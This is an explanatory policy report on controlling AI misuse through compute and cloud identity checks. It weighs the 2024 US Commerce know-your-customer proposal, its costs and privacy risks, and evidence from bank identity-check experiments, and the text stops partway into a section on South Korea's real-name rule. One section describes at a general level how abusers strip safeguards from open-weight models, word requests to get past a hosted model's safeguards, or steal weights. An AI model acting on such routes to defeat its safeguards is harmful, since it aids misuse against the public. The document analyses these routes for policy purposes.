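# Targeted and universal controls on AI misuse: restricting high-risk compute without verifying ordinary users

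## What is the choice between checking everyone and checking only high-risk use?

Some AI models can help a person find security holes in software, run a fraud or work towards a biological weapon. Governments and companies can try to keep this help from people who would misuse it in two ways. A universal identity check requires every customer to prove who they are before renting AI hardware or using a model. A targeted control applies only when there is a defined sign of high risk, such as a very large computation or a request for a dangerous capability.

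Much of the argument concerns hardware, because hardware is the easiest part of AI to control. Data, algorithms and trained models are files that people can copy and send anywhere, but chips are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that, as a result, outsiders can detect large data centres, sellers can refuse to supply chips, providers can measure how much work the chips do, and a small number of companies dominate the supply chain.

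### The basic terms

Compute is the processing power that trains or runs AI models, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. Both the graphics chip in a gaming computer and a warehouse of 100,000 specialised chips are compute. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a job, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Totals in AI are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁴, which is a one followed by 24 zeros.

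Training is the computation that produces a model from data. It adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output. A language model reads text in fragments called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. The first stage of training, pre-training, uses the most computation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller body of material, such as a collection of radiological images. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot plans a trip for someone.

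Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, so customers can only send requests to them over the internet. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove such safeguards much more easily from a model they hold themselves. Developers also cannot recall the copies that users have downloaded.

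Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) means rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI rents its compute, in 2026 mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A student who rents one chip for an afternoon buys the same kind of service.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. A bank asks for a passport before it opens an account, and looks more closely at a customer whose transfers do not fit their stated income. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that firms renting out large amounts of AI compute run similar checks on their customers.

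### Three places to put a control

Chip sellers come first in the chain, and governments control their sales abroad through export licences, but a licence is close to a one-time decision. Egan and Heim point out that once a chip has left the country, nobody can take it back or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster. Regulators have tried to extend control past the sale. A US rule in the Federal Register (2026) required, as one condition of certain licences to export advanced chips to China, that the buyer run KYC checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

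Cloud providers sit between chip sellers and the AI companies that rent the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) favours applying controls there because one provider typically serves many AI companies, already records each customer's compute use for billing, and can cut a customer off. Export rules long allowed Chinese companies to rent time on restricted American chips that they could not buy. In November 2026, BIS, the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, moved against this with a rule on remote access through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Another gap arises when an AI company owns its data centres, because the provider and customer are then the same firm. Heim and colleagues want rules to cover this internal use too.

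The last place to apply checks is the company that offers a finished model. It handles the requests and the answers, so it can judge what a customer is trying to do. A provider of bare hardware usually cannot, because it would need access to the customer's code and data. The training organisation BlueDot lists steps a model company could take: ask for an identity document or a photograph, ask what the customer intends, watch for suspicious patterns and report them to the police. These steps don't cover models that people download and run on their own machines.

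### Four routes to misuse

A person or group intent on misusing AI can train a dangerous model from scratch. They can download an open-weight model and run it unchanged, or fine-tune it to remove its safeguards or add a skill. They can use a hosted model, which stays on its developer's servers, and word their requests to get past its safeguards. They can also steal a closed model's weights or take over someone else's account.

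These routes need wildly different amounts of compute, and two rules of thumb show how different:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training takes more compute because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find how to adjust each parameter. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) uses the inference rule, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the training rule to both pre-training and fine-tuning.

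The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, which *UberWeb* (2026) converts to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. If each example had 10,000 tokens, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on that many would use 10 million tokens, or 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the formula. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so the ratio of compute equals the ratio of tokens, 3.6 million to one.

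The table below gives a low and a high case for each route that needs compute. The last column converts FLOP into time on a single server processor doing about 16 trillion operations a second, which is 60% of the peak speed that *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) gives for a current AMD chip. Nobody trains a large model on one processor, so the column is only meant to show how the amounts of compute compare.

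| Route | Example | FLOP | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 2 × 10²² | 35 years |
| Training from scratch | GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 million years |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | 8 billion parameters, 10 million tokens | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 8 hours |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | 100 billion active parameters, 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | 14 months |
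| Using a hosted model | One exchange of 6,000 tokens, 100 billion active parameters | 10¹⁵ | 75 seconds |
| Using a hosted model | A million such exchanges | 10²¹ | 2 years |
| Stealing a model or account | The theft itself | Almost none | – |

The GPT-6 Astra figure is the highest estimate in a database from the research group Epoch AI, as Our World in Data reported in December 2026. The true maximum may be higher, because about half of the notable models in the database have no figure, and many of those are the newest. Leading models can also be smaller. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including fine-tuning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Outsiders can estimate a single model's training compute only to within about an order of magnitude.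 Epoch AI, for example, puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

With a hosted model, the compute belongs to the company that runs it. An abuser supplies only an account and some text, so a check on who rents chips will miss them, even if the account is stolen. Someone who steals the model's weights needs hardware to run them but avoids the cost of training, which is hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. They can then remove the safeguards from a model more capable than the open ones. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

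The cheap routes can do real damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If that gap holds, checking customers before they can use a hosted model's hacking skills gives roughly half a year of protection before people can download a comparable model and run it with no check.

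### Who, how much, and what for

A targeted control needs a criterion for when it applies, which could depend on the customer's name, country or parent company. Egan and Heim, for instance, suggest barring firms on the Entity List, a US register of organisations under export restrictions, from renting large amounts of compute. This rule is easy to state, but a customer's name is weak evidence of what they will do with the chips.

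Another trigger is a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a legal duty begins. Cloud providers can apply one using the chip-hours they already bill for. It suits training from scratch, which uses huge amounts of compute, but is less suited to smaller workloads. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) simulated fraud, disinformation and deepfake campaigns and found that nearly all of them would run on consumer-grade hardware. The ordinary workloads Puri measured, including protein research and the transcription of customer service calls, all needed more compute than the campaigns did. A threshold low enough to cover the campaigns would therefore also cover these legitimate uses.

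The remaining trigger is purpose. For a cloud provider, purpose means the type of job, such as training or inference; for a model company, it can mean the particular skill a customer asks for. BlueDot gives the example of a security firm using AI to look for weaknesses in a bank's systems so that the bank can fix them. An unknown entity in North Korea might send the same requests. Purpose is the trigger closest to what people worry about, but judging it requires someone to examine the use and, in this example, to know the customer.

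Rules often combine criteria. For example, the November 2026 remote-access rule depends on both the customer and the quantity of compute. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

"Universal" and "targeted" are therefore the ends of a scale. Egan and Heim's scheme relies on identity checks but counts as targeted because the checks start only above a compute threshold that few customers reach. Lowering the threshold would subject more people to checks, and a threshold of zero would subject everyone to them. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal is closer to the universal end because it would have had US cloud providers identify their foreign customers. The policy database AGORA lists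 the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Checks also vary in how intrusive they are. Requiring everyone to provide a payment card is less intrusive than requiring everyone to provide a passport scan and a photograph.

### Two tests for any control

One way to judge a control is by which of the four routes it covers. A check on the largest renters of compute can catch a group training a dangerous model from scratch in a rented data centre. It doesn't affect a person fine-tuning a downloaded model at home, however strictly the provider applies it. It can also miss someone using a stolen account, because the account may be linked to a real customer's verified identity.

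The other test is how much the control burdens people who have done nothing suspicious. Checks take money and time, which weigh more on a student or a small firm than on a large company with a compliance department. They also reduce privacy. BlueDot observes that some people use chatbots as a therapist or a close friend, and an identity check ties those conversations to a verified name. Heim and colleagues see much less of a privacy problem at the top of the market, where the customers are a limited number of corporations and privacy law mostly protects individuals.

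The two tests conflict most over small amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to exclude small-scale compute from these controls, partly to protect privacy. They accept that some small-scale uses could pose major risks, and that stopping those uses will probably require tools other than control over compute.

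## What would identity checks on every cloud customer demand of ordinary users?

The most detailed plan for such checks is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule proposed on 29 January 2024 by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It would have required every American provider of IaaS, or rented computing, to find out which of its customers are foreign and verify who they are.

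### From a hacking order to an AI rule

The plan was originally aimed at ordinary hacking. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told Commerce to write a rule making US cloud providers verify their foreign customers. Commerce asked for views that September and received 21 comments. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, added that foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to run the same checks, and that providers would have to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with hacking. The 2024 proposal combined the requirements of both orders.

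The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the checks by pointing to foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, then switch to others before investigators can obtain the records through legal process. Some rent through foreign resellers, who may not record who their customers are. The bureau also noted in announcing the proposal that other industries already run know-your-customer (KYC) checks against fraud, theft and the financing of terrorism. It lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits. Several critics shared the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers. The technology think tank ITIF endorsed it in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but expected the proposed method to fail.

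Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024. The law firm Akin Gump expected a final rule to follow, in *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, but Commerce appears never to have issued one. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the status as "processing consultation".

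The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was behind the reseller and AI-training duties, on 20 January 2025. The 2021 order is separate and was still part of the national emergency over hacking in the White House's *An Executive Order Taking Additional Steps to Deal with the National Emergency* (2025), sent to Congress four days before the revocation. Commerce might therefore still be able to revive the identity checks without the AI provisions. Morrison Foerster explains that Commerce's remote-access rule of November 2026 is much narrower and applies only above a set amount of compute.

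### What a customer would hand over

Suppose a student in Nairobi wants to try a small American server for a week, free of charge. The proposal has no minimum amount of compute and expressly includes free trials, so the student needs to pass the check. Before opening the account, the provider must collect:

- the student's full legal name
- a home or business address, and the places from which the student will use the server
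- an email address and a telephone number
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, an account number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- the IP addresses from which the student uses or manages the account, with the date and time of each access

An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection and often reveals roughly where the user is. The student fills in the first four items once, while the last, a log of IP addresses, grows for as long as the account exists.

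The provider must then verify the student's identity. It can examine documents such as a passport, use other methods such as checking the details against a database, or do both. Each provider designs its own procedure, which Commerce calls a customer identification program, but the procedure must give it a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. Executive Order 13984, reposted by Beaufort County Now as *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, had listed national identification numbers among the records to keep. Commerce left them out of the proposal because it thought checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

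If the check fails, the provider can refuse the account or allow limited use under closer monitoring while it tries again to verify the customer. It must also plan for honest customers who fail the check and for people whose details someone has stolen to open an account.

A company must also identify its beneficial owners, meaning any individual who owns at least 25% of it or substantially controls it. These owners go through the same checks as the person who opens the account, and the company must tell the provider about any new beneficial owner. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for web hosts, data centres and similar firms, cloud providers rarely ask about owners today, and many companies treat the information as a commercial secret.

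The provider keeps all this for at least two years after the customer closes the account or last uses it. If the student keeps the server for five years, the provider will hold the record of the first login for at least seven. The provider must limit access to employees who need it and protect the records, for example by encryption. Each year it must certify to Commerce that its program is up to date. A provider that breaks the rule could face civil penalties, or criminal ones if it did so deliberately.

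| | Foreign customer | US customer |
|---|---|---|
| At sign-up | Gives all the details listed above | Gives enough to show US status |
| Check | Provider verifies identity before opening the account | Provider tests the claim to be a US person |
| Company's owners | Provider identifies and verifies each foreign owner | Provider confirms that every owner is a US person |
| Records | At least two years after closure or last use | No required period |
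| Training a large AI model | Provider reports it to Commerce | No report |

### Why a rule about foreigners reaches everyone

Commerce meant the burden on Americans to be light, and the table makes it look that way. Once a provider has established that a customer and all the owners are US persons, it has no further duties for that customer. But a foreign hacker will also claim to be American, so the provider can't simply believe the claim, and the proposal requires "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who makes it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition and the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, both conclude that a provider can be confident of complying only if it verifies every customer.

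The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, takes "US person" to mean a citizen or permanent resident. Under that definition, an American driving licence would not prove that a customer is a US person, because foreign visitors can obtain one too. To prove it, customers would need a passport, a green card or perhaps a birth certificate.

The proposal's own definition is wider, since it also includes anyone located in the United States, such as a foreign tourist in Chicago. This weakens the argument that providers would need proof of citizenship, but location is easy to fake online. A hacker abroad can appear to be in Chicago by sending traffic through a machine there. A cautious provider would probably still want a document, and the proposal does not state which documents are enough.

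Commerce was inconsistent about what Americans would have to provide. Its explanation of the rule describes providers collecting the full list of details from all prospective customers and verifying only the foreign ones, but the draft legal text requires the list only from foreign customers and owners. A provider worried about penalties would have reason to collect the details from everyone.

### Would it cover web hosting, VPNs and storage?

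The number of people affected also depends on the definition of IaaS. The proposal defines it as a service that provides processing, storage, networks or similar resources and lets the customer run software that is "not predefined". A rented server meets both conditions because the customer can install anything on it. A folder for family photographs provides storage, but the customer runs no software there. Chatbots also seem to fall outside the definition, because a person chatting with a hosted AI model is using the developer's software.

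Commerce then made this boundary less clear in its commentary. It said the definition would include content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to readers, proxy services, which pass on a user's traffic, and domain name resolution, which translates a web address into the number of the machine that holds the site. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objects that customers generally can't run their own software on these services, so the services fail the second condition. If they count anyway, it is hard to see why other services that fail it would not.

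Virtual private networks (VPNs) are the clearest example. A VPN encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through another machine, which hides the user's location from the sites they visit, so it could easily count as a proxy service. Web hosting is less clear, because some hosts let customers install programs and others only let them fill in a template. The Coalition warns that a broad reading would require an identity check to start a blog or share photographs from a cloud folder. It presents this as the worst case and disagrees with that reading, but it cites the Motion Picture Association, which argued for an even broader one that included online advertising and payment services.

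Commerce could have fixed much of this by listing more exclusions. It had already excluded firms that only register domain names. Without a longer list, companies would have had to guess what the rule covered. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the law firm Fenwick pointed to the significant civil and criminal penalties. Checking too many people would lose a host some customers, but it would avoid the risk of prosecution for checking too few.

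### Twenty minutes or several months

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that one check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, based on an hourly labor cost of $118. That rate is the average hourly wage of an operations manager, doubled to allow for benefits and overheads. The bureau assumed that each provider would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed a check, and it put the number of providers between 20 and 1,837. The low figure is 80% of a core group of 25 providers, and the high figure adds every telecommunications reseller in the country. Checks alone would cost between about $78,000 and $71.5 million a year. All the other duties would bring the total to between roughly $271,000 and $172 million.

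The Internet Infrastructure Coalition countered this with a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells KYC software. The banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each KYC review and took 31 to 210 days to finish one. At $500 a check, Commerce's upper estimate of the annual cost of checks would rise from $71.5 million to about $920 million.

The two figures cover different work, however. Commerce's $39 includes the staff time needed to collect and verify one new customer's details, but not the software, the outside verification company or the secure storage. A bank's review usually also examines where the client's money comes from and how likely the client is to launder it, and the client may be a company with several layers of owners.

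The survey's staffing numbers suggest that these reviews take a lot of work. Almost all the banks had between 500 and 3,000 full-time KYC staff, and most handled 2,000 to 4,000 cases a month. Even with the fewest staff and the most cases in those ranges, each case would take about two and a half working days of staff time. Checking a student's passport shouldn't take that long. The 31 to 210 days also cover the whole process, and a bank may spend much of that time waiting for documents.

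Commerce's estimate of the number of accounts looks weaker than its estimate of the cost of each check. A thousand new accounts a year is fewer than three a day, which seems far too low for a large cloud company with customers around the world. At $39 each, a provider opening a million foreign accounts a year would spend $39 million, more than half of Commerce's upper estimate for checks at all 1,837 firms. Automated checks could cost less than $39, but a provider has to build the system first. One member of the Coalition estimated that this would take a smaller company at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million, whereas Commerce allowed 80 hours and $9,440 to develop the program.

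Both sides counted costs to business, so neither figure includes the customer's own time, although customers would probably pay some of the provider's costs through higher prices. Small virtual servers rent for as little as $5 a month, so a $39 check costs almost as much as renting one for eight months. That cost would give providers a reason to stop offering free trials to foreigners.

### The legal objection and the part it leaves standing

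The Stored Communications Act is a US law that protects the customer records of communications and computing companies. It applies to any "remote computing service", which means a company that offers the public computer storage or processing over a network. The Center for Democracy & Technology argues that most IaaS providers fit this description. If they do, the government needs a subpoena, a court order or a warrant to make them hand over a customer's name, address or payment details. There are exceptions, such as consent or an emergency that threatens someone's life, but renting servers to a foreign customer does not count as such an emergency.

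The proposal would have required providers to send Commerce these details whenever they knew that a foreign customer was training, or might train, the kind of large AI model that could help with hacking. Commerce would not have needed a subpoena or a judge's approval. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president broad powers over foreign transactions during a national emergency. The Center argued that a general emergency power can't override a specific law about customer records. It wanted Commerce to drop the reports or limit them to companies outside the Stored Communications Act.

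This is a strong objection to the reports, but it doesn't apply to the identity checks. The Center accepts that the Act allows a duty to collect and keep records, because the records stay with the provider until investigators bring the right legal papers. A revived rule might well contain only the checks, since the AI reports came from the executive order that President Trump revoked.

Other legal arguments are broader and less developed. The Consumer Choice Center claims that notifying the police without a judge's order or any suspicion of a crime would violate the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition doubts that the emergency law lets Commerce regulate dealings between Americans, and argues that the department failed to weigh costs against benefits as administrative law requires. No court has had to rule on these arguments because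 there was no final rule to challenge.

### What can happen to the records

Collecting the data may harm people even if it is lawful. The Center for Democracy & Technology considers two years of records out of proportion to the risk of abuse, because the duty covers every foreign customer. It sees a smaller risk for Americans, but expects many providers to keep copies of the documents Americans use to prove their status. It considers American journalists, dissidents and business people who often travel abroad particularly vulnerable. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition worries about people living under repressive governments, who rely on the privacy of VPNs and file storage. Most of them are not US persons, so they would face the full check, and a provider that could not verify them might have to turn them away.

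The Consumer Choice Center adds that the records would be of little use because the police can already get a warrant for customer data. This misses Commerce's main point, because a warrant only produces what a company has recorded, and a reseller that never asked for customers' names can't provide them.

The Consumer Choice Center makes a stronger point when it warns that thousands of firms would hold personal data that hackers could steal. Companies that collect identity documents have repeatedly failed to protect them. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an attack on a customer-service contractor might have exposed photographs of government identity documents from about 70,000 users. The contractor had been using the photographs to review appeals about users' ages.

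In May 2025 Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that must by law verify its customers' identities, reported a data theft that affected 69,461 people. Criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customer records, including images of passports and driving licences. In July 2025 Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they have dated, said intruders had accessed about 13,000 selfies and ID photos that users had sent to verify their accounts.

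None of these companies rents out servers, and the largest cloud providers probably protect data better than Tea did. But Commerce rejected an exemption for small firms in its proposal, arguing that hackers could use even a small provider to attack a whole network. Of the telecommunications resellers in its upper estimate, 99% had fewer than 500 employees. Large companies can leak data too, as Discord and Coinbase both did through people who handled customer support.

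Customers can quickly change a stolen password, but not their name, birth date or face. A leak of the proposed records would also reveal when and from where each customer had logged in. For a dissident who rents a server to publish under a false name, a leaked login history could be more dangerous than a leaked passport scan.

### People who can't produce a document

Some people would fail the check because they have no official proof of identity. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had none. Many are children, and many others are too poor to be likely cloud customers, so far fewer would try to rent a server.

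The problem also exists in rich countries. The Brennan Center for Justice and the University of Maryland estimated from a 2023 survey that 21.3 million voting-age US citizens, or about 9%, can't readily get hold of proof of citizenship. About 3.8 million had none at all. If providers demanded the documents on the Center for Democracy & Technology's list, many of these people would struggle to show that they were American.

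The proposal anticipated customers who lack the requested documents. Every provider would have to explain how it verifies them, and could accept other evidence or refuse the account. A provider has little to gain from spending an hour on someone who wants a $5 server, especially when a mistake could bring a penalty. Small customers would therefore be more likely than large ones to get an automated refusal instead of a phone call and a second chance.

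### Would collecting less, or deleting sooner, be enough?

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only what a task needs. Commerce had partly applied this by dropping national identification numbers. The draft also lets a provider keep a description of a document instead of a copy, such as a note that an employee checked a valid Kenyan passport on 3 March. Providers that did this would not hold the kind of images that leaked from Discord and Coinbase. The Center for Democracy & Technology expects many firms to keep copies anyway, in case an auditor asks for evidence. Commerce could address this by forbidding copies or by promising to accept the description.

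The rest is harder to reduce because investigators want it. The log of IP addresses and login times is the most intrusive item but also one of the most useful for tracing an attack. Commerce chose to have records kept for two years so that police could still find them when they came to suspect an account. A shorter period would protect honest customers but lose some evidence. The Center asks for less data and a shorter period but doesn't propose a number.

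Prompt deletion works much better for Americans, because a passport scan serves no further purpose under the rule once the provider knows that the customer is a US person. The Center wants Commerce to require providers to destroy the scan at that point, and Commerce has asked for comments on secure deletion for accounts that only US persons use. Investigators would lose almost nothing, but the safeguard depends on firms keeping their promises. Tea had told its users that it deleted verification photographs, but it had kept the ones that were stolen in an old storage system.

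A privacy-preserving credential goes further, because the provider never receives the document. A passport office could issue a digital file to a citizen's phone with separate entries for name, birth date and nationality. The office combines each entry with a random number and turns the result into a short code, called a hash, from which nobody can feasibly recover the entry. Then it signs the list of codes. When a cloud provider asks about nationality, the phone sends that entry, its random number and the signed list. The provider recomputes the code, finds it on the list and checks the signature. It learns that the customer is American but doesn't learn the customer's name.

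The signed list is the same each time, so two companies could compare lists to recognise a shared customer. To prevent this, the office can issue many single-use lists, or the phone can send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a valid signed entry exists without revealing the list. In either case, the phone also has to prove that it holds a secret key tied to the credential, so that a thief can't use the credential just by copying the file.

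For Americans, a credential that proved only that the holder is a US person would answer most of the privacy objection, because the rule needs nothing else from them. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked whether companies had privacy-enhancing ways to verify identity, so it was at least open to the idea. But few Americans hold a credential that states their citizenship, and federal support for digital identity has since weakened. Biometric Update's *Trump directive rewrites cybersecurity policy, strips digital ID framework* describes an order from June 2025 that reduced this support.

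For foreign customers, an anonymous credential conflicts with the purpose of the rule, because Commerce wanted providers to keep names that investigators could request. As a compromise, the provider could encrypt each name and give the key to a separate body that would use it only on a court's order. A hacker who broke into the provider would then be unable to read the names. But hackers could target the body holding the keys instead, and a dissident would have to trust both that body and the American courts.

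Credentials would help people without documents very little, because the offices that issue credentials normally require the same passports and birth certificates. Those customers would still need a provider willing to verify them in some other way.

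## Do universal identity checks stop determined abusers?

In 2023, a few months before the Commerce Department published its proposal, an advisory committee of technology and telecommunications executives told the White House that identity checks on foreign cloud customers were unlikely to reduce abuse. The White House had asked the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) to study how foreign hackers misuse American servers, and the committee examined the checks that President Trump's 2021 order called for.

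### The committee's verdict

NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* mainly argues that the hackers US investigators most want to catch, such as those working for foreign governments, are also the best at passing for Americans. They can connect through an American IP address, give an American postal address and phone number, or break into someone else's rented server instead of renting their own. Stricter rules for foreigners give them one more reason to do so.

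The committee also expected side effects. Sellers of false identities would find new buyers, some attackers would move to foreign hosts that don't cooperate with American investigators, and some honest foreign customers would move to Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei. Experts who briefed the committee complained that the planned checks did little about foreign resellers, whose customers are often the abusers. Commerce later responded by proposing that resellers run the same checks.

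The committee had almost no data, so its verdict is an informed judgement. Nobody had shown it a rigorous study of the problem, and it could not tell how common the abuse was. One government official admitted having no data on whether the checks would be useful. Some representatives of the financial industry considered their own KYC checks of limited use.

Some of the people making that judgement had money at stake. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, and Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, chaired the group that wrote the report, and staff from Google, Microsoft and Oracle belonged to it. Most of these companies rent out servers and would have had to pay for the checks. Two officials from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, were also members, and an Amazon spokesperson said the full committee had approved the recommendations unanimously.

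The White House disagreed. In *Tech industry leaders and White House clash*, a senior official told The Record that responsible companies in most industries know who their customers are, particularly when those customers could abuse the service. Michael Daniel, a former Obama administration official, said in the same article that the security problem was real, but that banks had spent billions on KYC. He asked whether a cheaper and less intrusive method could find the malicious accounts.

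### Who gets past an identity check

An identity check tests whether someone can produce acceptable identity documents, which has little to do with what they plan to do. A person who intends serious harm has a strong reason to obtain false or borrowed documents, and often has the money and contacts to do it. Honest customers have no reason to evade the check, so they lose time and privacy and are sometimes refused by mistake. The check mostly stops abusers who make little effort to get around it. This selection problem applies to any check that people can prepare for.

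Using another person's identity documents can be cheap. South Korea requires proof of identity from anyone who opens a mobile phone account. The newspaper Asia Economy reported that strangers offered a member of an online forum 20,000 won, roughly $18, for each prepaid phone activated. The member sent them copies of an identity card and a bankbook. The documents were genuine, so even a careful inspection would have found nothing wrong.

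An abuser can also buy an account that has already passed the check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal market for stolen cloud logins, often for accounts their owners no longer use.

### Thirty abusers and ten thousand false alarms

Abusers are also rare, so even a fairly accurate check can flag many more legitimate customers than abusers. Suppose a cloud company has one million customers, 100 of whom are abusers. Its check flags 30% of the abusers and 1% of everyone else, perhaps because a passport photo is blurred or a name resembles one on a watchlist. The check would then flag 30 abusers and about 10,000 legitimate customers.

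- Abusers flagged: 100 × 0.30 = 30
- Honest customers flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only 30 of the 10,029 flags are correct, or about one in 334, and 70 abusers still get accounts. The check clears 99% of honest customers, but there are 9,999 honest customers for every abuser, so the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the abusers it catches.

If staff spent 20 minutes on each flag, the time Commerce allowed for a whole check, they would need about 3,340 hours, or 111 hours for each abuser caught. That might be worth it to prevent a serious attack. A company could avoid this work by refusing everyone the system flags, but that would shut out almost 10,000 honest people.

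The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last row assumes that a sign of high risk, such as a very large compute order, identifies 1,000 customers, including half of the abusers.

| Version of the check | Abusers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 | 9,999 | 0.3% |
| Catches every abuser | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
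| Covers only the 1,000 high-risk customers | 15 | 10 | 60% |

Even if a check caught every abuser, 99 out of 100 of its flags would be wrong. Checking a narrower group helps much more, but the company then catches 15 abusers instead of 30, and the 50 abusers outside the group face no check. This approach also depends on finding a sign that predicts abuse.

The 30% catch rate is misleading because of the selection problem. Suppose 90 of the 100 abusers are careless and ten are skilled. A check that caught a third of the careless abusers and none of the skilled ones would still catch 30% overall. If the skilled ten would do most of the damage, the check would prevent far less than 30% of it.

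These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones for cloud customers. But other industries have tried identity checks on a large scale, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Banks

Banking rules require banks to check risky customers more closely. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested whether banks do this. They set up shell companies, which are firms with no real business, and emailed the world's internationally connected banks to ask for corporate accounts. Some companies looked like risks for corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. The banks replied, offered accounts and properly identified the owners at nearly the same rates for every type of company.

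An earlier version of the paper, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), reports that 12 companies approached 12,000 banks and other financial firms, covering every country. The researchers varied the business on offer from $500,000 to $30 million, which made no significant difference, so greed doesn't seem to explain why banks were so relaxed about risk. The researchers' preferred explanation is that staff follow the same routine for every customer.

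Terrorism-related requests were a partial exception, because banks refused or ignored them more often, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). But in about a third of the replies that asked for documents, banks did not specify that these had to identify the company's real owner, so a criminal could have sent someone else's passport.

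The same researchers, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, had earlier tested firms that set up shell companies. *Global Shell Games* describes how they sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms in 182 countries. Here, offering to pay extra did make firms less likely to follow the identification rules, according to an article on this research, *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014). Firms in tax havens obeyed the rules more often than firms in rich democracies.

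These experiments give good reason to doubt that a legal duty to know customers makes companies good at spotting dangerous ones, even in an industry where regulators have imposed fines of billions of dollars. They don't measure how much crime the checks prevent, because the researchers counted replies to emails and had no data on criminals who never approached a bank. A cloud company would also rely more on software than a bank does. Software would make fewer exceptions for customers who pay extra, but it would still run the same checks on everyone.

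### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, large South Korean websites had to verify the identity of anyone who commented, usually by matching a name to a national registration number. People could still post under a nickname, but the government hoped they would be more polite if they knew the police could find them. The rule covered 35 websites at first and 153 in 2009, after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users.

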